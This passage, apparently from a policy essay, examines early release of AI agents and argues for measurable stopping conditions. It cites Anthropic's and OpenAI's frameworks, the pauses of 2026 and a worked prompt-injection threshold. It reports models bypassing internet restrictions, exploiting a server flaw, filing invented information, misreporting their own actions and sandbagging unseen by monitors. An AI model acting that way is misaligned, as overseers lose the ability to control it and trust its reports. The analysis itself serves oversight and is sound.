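California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. An agent deleting a rental company's bookings would fall far below that threshold. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including those that cause serious harm to property. The US government suspended access to two Claude models in 2026 using export controls, which have little to do with accidents.

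### How far the comparison holds

In some ways, agents are easier to test than cars. The formula in *Driving to Safety* applies to any rare failure. If an agent did a million tasks a day for three days and none went seriously wrong, its maker could be 95% confident that the rate of serious failures was below one in a million. Waymo needed years to collect comparable evidence. Most mistakes by agents are also much less harmful than a car crash.

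It is hard to know that none of the three million tasks went wrong. A car that hits something leaves damage and witnesses, and schools could spot Waymo's cars passing their buses. But if an agent sends an email to the wrong person, it looks like the user's own mistake, and the user may never find out. Driving is also a single task, and officials already have a rough human error rate for it. Nobody has a similar rate for booking flights or sorting email, let alone for everything an agent can do.

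The formula also assumes that the system stays the same during testing. Waymo updates its software, but its cars keep doing the same job. OpenAI gave Operator a new model and new abilities within six months of launch, so evidence about an early version may be out of date before testers finish collecting it.

The lessons about people should transfer best to AI agents, since they do not depend on the machine. Tesla's customers and Uber's paid driver both stopped paying attention to a system that usually worked, much as users of coding agents come to approve requests without reading them. Google responded by building a system that was safe enough to work without a supervisor in some places, and running it only there. An AI company could similarly let an agent act alone on a few kinds of task and expand the list as evidence comes in.

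Waymo's freeway trouble suggests treating each addition to that list as a new release. Millions of miles on city streets did not prepare Waymo's cars for closed freeway lanes, and an agent's good record with code may be weak evidence of how it will handle someone's bank account.

Outside checks should transfer to AI agents as well, although they would need new laws or agreements. Tesla and Waymo each released a fix that later crashes or violations called into question, and regulators could investigate because they had evidence beyond the companies' own tests. Waymo also voluntarily paused freeway rides in May, but by autumn its cars were driving into closed lanes again, and the state stopped them.

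## When would the argument tell a company to stop?

California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways because the state had issued their permits, but no government had issued a permit for the first computer-using agents. Any rule for stopping them had to come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

A company that relies on the argument for early release seems to need a stopping condition, a rule stated in advance about what finding would make it halt, narrow or reverse a release. The main reason for releasing early is that mistakes do little harm, so it no longer applies once mistakes become seriously harmful. The company should be able to explain how it will recognise that point and what it will do when it gets there.

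### What the companies promised at launch

Anthropic wanted to introduce computer use while its models still needed only ASL-2 safeguards, but it didn't explain in its launch post what it would do with the feature once a model needed stronger ones. It also expected the feature to improve rapidly, so it had reason to think the agent wouldn't stay weak for long.

In fairness, Anthropic was comparing two dates for introducing computer use, and it never argued for withdrawing the feature later. The early start was meant to prepare for ASL-3 models, so under that argument their arrival was not a reason to stop offering the feature.

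Even on the fair reading, Anthropic needed some way to check that it had dealt with the safety problems before it gave computer use to more dangerous models, and it didn't state one. In August 2025, three months after releasing its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, it was running a small pilot of a browser extension whose new defences still let through 11.2% of test attacks.

OpenAI came closer to stating a condition when it planned to widen access to Operator once it was confident in the agent's safety. But it did not say how it would measure that confidence, and the plan did not cover narrowing access again.

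The condition also didn't apply to every kind of expansion. In the launch announcement, OpenAI promised to offer developers the model behind Operator "soon", without mentioning confidence. It released the model to selected developers on 11 March 2025, 47 days after the launch. In an addition to the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that developers could now run the model outside a browser, where a prompt injection could do more damage, and that people could use it for spam or fraud in greater volume. It kept some of Operator's safety checks and supplied a ready-made isolated environment. It supported the decision with new red-team tests, but cited nothing it had learned from Operator's first seven weeks of use.

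When OpenAI launched Operator, it had one real stopping condition. Its Preparedness Framework required a model to rate medium or below after safeguards. Operator met that requirement, but OpenAI changed it within three months.

### When the models stopped being weak

Both companies publish scales of danger, which makes it possible to date the end of the low-stakes period by their own standards.

| Date | What the company concluded | Time since its first computer-using agent |
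|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution | 7 months |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | 6 months |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time | About a year |
| August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | 18 months |
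| September 2026 | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity | 19 months |

The first two entries are less definite than they look. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. It could no longer rule out the need as clearly as it had for earlier models, and it wanted to practise using the safeguards before they became necessary. It also reserved the right to remove them if later tests showed the model didn't need them.

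The dates also concern a different kind of danger. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 measures for released models narrowly at people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they don't address an agent that deletes all of somebody's email. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The espionage campaign of 2025 and the loss of PocketOS's database did far less harm than that.

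Neither scale measures the harm that agents do through ordinary mistakes and misuse, so critics can't treat May 2025 as the month when agents became dangerous. But Anthropic chose this scale to justify its timing, and by that standard the period it described lasted seven months.

In April 2025, less than three months after launching its Operator agent, OpenAI wrote that in the areas its Preparedness Framework covers, "our models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy. It expected models to soon be capable of creating a meaningful risk of severe harm.

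### How OpenAI's deployment rule changed

OpenAI's original rule, set in December 2023 in the first version of the framework, allowed it to deploy only models with a "post-mitigation" score (their rating after safeguards) of medium or below, and to continue developing only those that scored high or below. OpenAI (2025) still described this as the current rule on 7 February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments. OpenAI replaced the rule on 15 April, 82 days after Operator's launch.

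OpenAI may now deploy a model with High capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model has Critical capability, it needs such safeguards during development too, and OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

OpenAI's old rule allowed it to release a dangerous model if safeguards brought the model's risk rating down to medium. Fortune (2025) made the rule sound stricter by reporting that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium and would now consider releasing high-risk models. OpenAI now judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and no longer has to rate the model after safeguards and compare the rating with a fixed level. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI never specified how sure it has to be, so the framework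 "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI also changed which dangers it tracks, and this mattered more for agents. It dropped persuasion, the only category in which Operator had rated above low, from the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would handle persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning.

It also split up the model autonomy category. OpenAI kept a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, but moved two abilities, acting for long periods without direction and replicating autonomously, to a list for further research. That list has no release thresholds because OpenAI didn't think it understood these risks well enough. A high score on OpenAI's replication test could have blocked Operator's release in January 2025, but after April it would mainly have been a reason to start tracking the risk again.

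Three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first agent it treated as High. The old rule might not have stopped the release, since OpenAI could have argued that the safeguards brought the risk down to medium, but it would have had to make that argument against a published limit. The timing fits a suspicion critics may have, that OpenAI removed the limit because it would soon need to. It also fits the answer defenders can give, that OpenAI wrote the old rule when no model was close to High and that it was sensible to plan for safeguards before one arrived.

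### The stops of 2026

Both companies did stop things in 2026.

| When | What the company stopped | Did a rule stated in advance require it? |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused some research work with its strongest models after the Hugging Face incident | No |
| August | OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Partly |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | No |
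| September | OpenAI again paused training of some of its most capable models | No |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | It applied a standard, but had not published a measure |
| October | Anthropic restricted live internet access in its internal tests | No |
| By November | OpenAI cut live internet access from frontier training | No |

The clearest test of a stopping rule came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Its framework called for a halt to development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced stricter controls the same day, paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them, and continued the rest. It did apply the rule, but leniently, because it set the standard only when it needed one and so never had to halt everything.

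It needed only 25 more days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rates the model Critical and its safeguards good enough for release. Two days later the company released the model, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", but limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's longer pause in training was a judgement call. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, so that it could secure its research systems after the Hugging Face incident and the results on Astra. It restarted its largest run on 28 August. By then it was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to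 rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it paused some training again in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests before release, which is when critics most want a company to stop. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. In some tests it misreported its own actions.

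Jain gave no figure for the bar, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell or whether its successor will face the same test. The framework also has no threshold for misleading users. OpenAI stopped this model because its staff thought it wasn't good enough, which reflects well on them but doesn't commit OpenAI to anything next time.

Anthropic restricted live internet access after reviewing its own tests. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* described some of the findings. One model hit an error in a university's online tool, found a flaw in it, and used the flaw to run commands on the server. Another sent a police tip form containing invented information, which was flagged as spam. Anthropic promised to keep the restriction until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. This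 promise has the same gap as OpenAI's promise about Operator.

By 18 November, OpenAI thought the responsible approach was to train its frontier models with no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. These reviews could become stopping conditions if OpenAI published what a model must achieve to pass.

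Companies kept expanding their public agents during this period. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI launched dots the day after shelving Astra, and Anthropic launched Duet in October. On 5 November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI had used the model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. CNA also reported that OpenAI planned to offer the model to all approved customers of that security programme within weeks.

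There is a decent case for pausing laboratory work while leaving products on sale. The worst failures of 2026 happened in training and testing, where safeguards were weaker. OpenAI tested the safeguards its products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If that is right, OpenAI stopped the activity that needed stopping. But neither company had specified what finding about a public agent would make it pull back, so keeping the agents on sale doesn't show that they had passed any test.

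### What a usable condition needs

A stopping condition needs a quantity that somebody measures regularly, a threshold that automatically triggers an action, a person or team with the authority to take that action, and a date for reviewing the rule. Without a quantity and a threshold, people can argue indefinitely about whether to stop. Without a required action, a company can cross the threshold, publish a report and carry on.

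| Rule | Quantity | Threshold | Action | Who acts | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's wider access, January 2025 | None | "Confident" | Widen access | OpenAI | None |
| Critical cybersecurity, April 2025 | Tests and expert judgement | Unaided attacks on well-protected systems | Halt development until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group | None fixed |
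| Monitoring of research, August 2026 | Alerts from a monitor | Staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | Pause the activity | Safety, security and research teams | None given |

The rule for monitoring research is the best of these. When the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the three teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within half an hour that the alarm is false. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to continue, the opposite of what Miles Brundage feared when he criticised OpenAI's account of GPT-2. But the rule halts only one training run or test, and OpenAI has announced nothing like it for a whole product.

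The Critical threshold is loosely worded. After the Hugging Face incident, an expert told Fortune (2026) that on "a plain reading" the agents had already crossed it. They had worked for a weekend without help and linked several zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. But one version of the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", which leaves room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this, and later called Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

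### An example: prompt injection in a browser agent

Prompt injection suits a stopping condition because companies already measure it. The number of times attackers take over an agent each day is roughly

$$H = N \times e \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $e$ is the share that encounter an attack, and $s$ is the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose an agent does a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 encounters an attack. If the company decides to tolerate at most one takeover a day, no more than 1% of attacks can succeed. If use grows tenfold, the limit falls to 0.1%. A company that wrote only "1%" into its rule would allow ten takeovers a day after that growth, so it should fix the number of takeovers and work out the percentage from it. These figures are invented, and $e$ is the hardest to estimate, because a company sees only the attacks it detects.

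The company then has to test whether attacks on the agent succeed less than 1% of the time. If 299 attacks all fail, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But a single successful attack fails this test, so an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would fail it 78% of the time. A fairer test would use 3,000 attacks and allow up to 20 successes. The 0.5% agent would pass about 92% of the time, and an agent at exactly 1% would pass less than 4% of the time. The calculation treats attacks as independent, so testers would need to spread them over many different pages and tasks.

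OpenAI's tests of Operator were much too small to check it against the limit. Even if all 31 prompt injections had failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as about 9%. Seven of the 31 worked on the model, and the monitor missed one attack in 77. If the two defences fail independently, about $0.226 \times 0.013$, or 0.3%, of attacks would beat both, which is under the limit. But the monitor detected only 79% of attacks before OpenAI updated it for new ones, and at that rate 4.7% would have succeeded, which is over the limit. Because the result depends on whether the testers use attacks the company has already seen, the rule should require new ones.

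The action need not be a shutdown:

| Successful attacks out of 3,000 | What happens within a day |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | The agent keeps its current permissions |
| 21 to 150 | The agent has to ask before acting on any site where the user is signed in |
| More than 150 | The agent can't open email, financial or medical sites |
| Nobody ran the test on time | The same as for more than 150 |

The last row matters because a company in a hurry is more likely to postpone a test than to ignore a bad result. The strictest level removes access instead of adding more approval requests, because users stop reading them.

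The head of security could have authority to impose the restrictions, as long as their pay doesn't depend on sales of the agent. The chief executive could overrule the decision but would have to publish the reason. The company would repeat the test every three months and before each change of model, and recalculate the limit as use grew.

Anthropic's figures suggest that a rule like this would have made a difference. In November 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with safeguards, slightly over the 1% limit, so subscribers would have received the extension with extra approvals. In a later test with stronger attacks, 16.7% succeeded against the same model and safeguards, and the extension would have lost access to email. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5, which would have restored that access if the test was large enough. Users would have had a less convenient product for some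 months, and it's hard to know whether that would have been worthwhile, because nobody has published how many users attackers harmed in that time.

### Do fixed thresholds go out of date?

Many people who work on AI safety rightly distrust fixed numbers, because tests quickly become outdated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws.

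Companies can also game thresholds. If crossing one would hurt the company, staff have a reason to rate a model just below it or tune the model to the test. Models might game them too. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. It was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. OpenAI stressed that these results came mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

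People can also use judgement to catch problems that a rule leaves out. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its staff disliked how the model behaved, even though nothing in the Preparedness Framework's thresholds would have stopped it.

A company can keep the same limit on the harm it will tolerate, such as one takeover a day, even as attackers improve and the test it uses to estimate that harm goes out of date. The rule can require a new test every three months, written by outsiders. Counts of confirmed takeovers in real use would add a check that is harder to tune a model for.

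Companies will sometimes have good reasons to change the limit. They could tighten it at any time but loosen it only after, say, six months' public notice. If OpenAI had followed this rule, the change it published in April 2025 would not have applied to ChatGPT agent that July. OpenAI would have had to show that the agent rated medium or below after safeguards, or wait until October.

A company with a rule can also still use its judgement, since it can always stop sooner than the rule requires. The rule matters most when stopping is expensive. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and planned to release other models soon, so it gave up less than a company with nothing else to sell would have. We don't yet know whether it would make the same decision about a model its revenue depended on.

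A rule has some use even if the company later abandons it. Because OpenAI had published its medium-risk limit, outsiders could see when it dropped the limit and ask why. OpenAI had also promised to wait until it was confident in Operator, but when it widened access in July 2025, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had met that condition.
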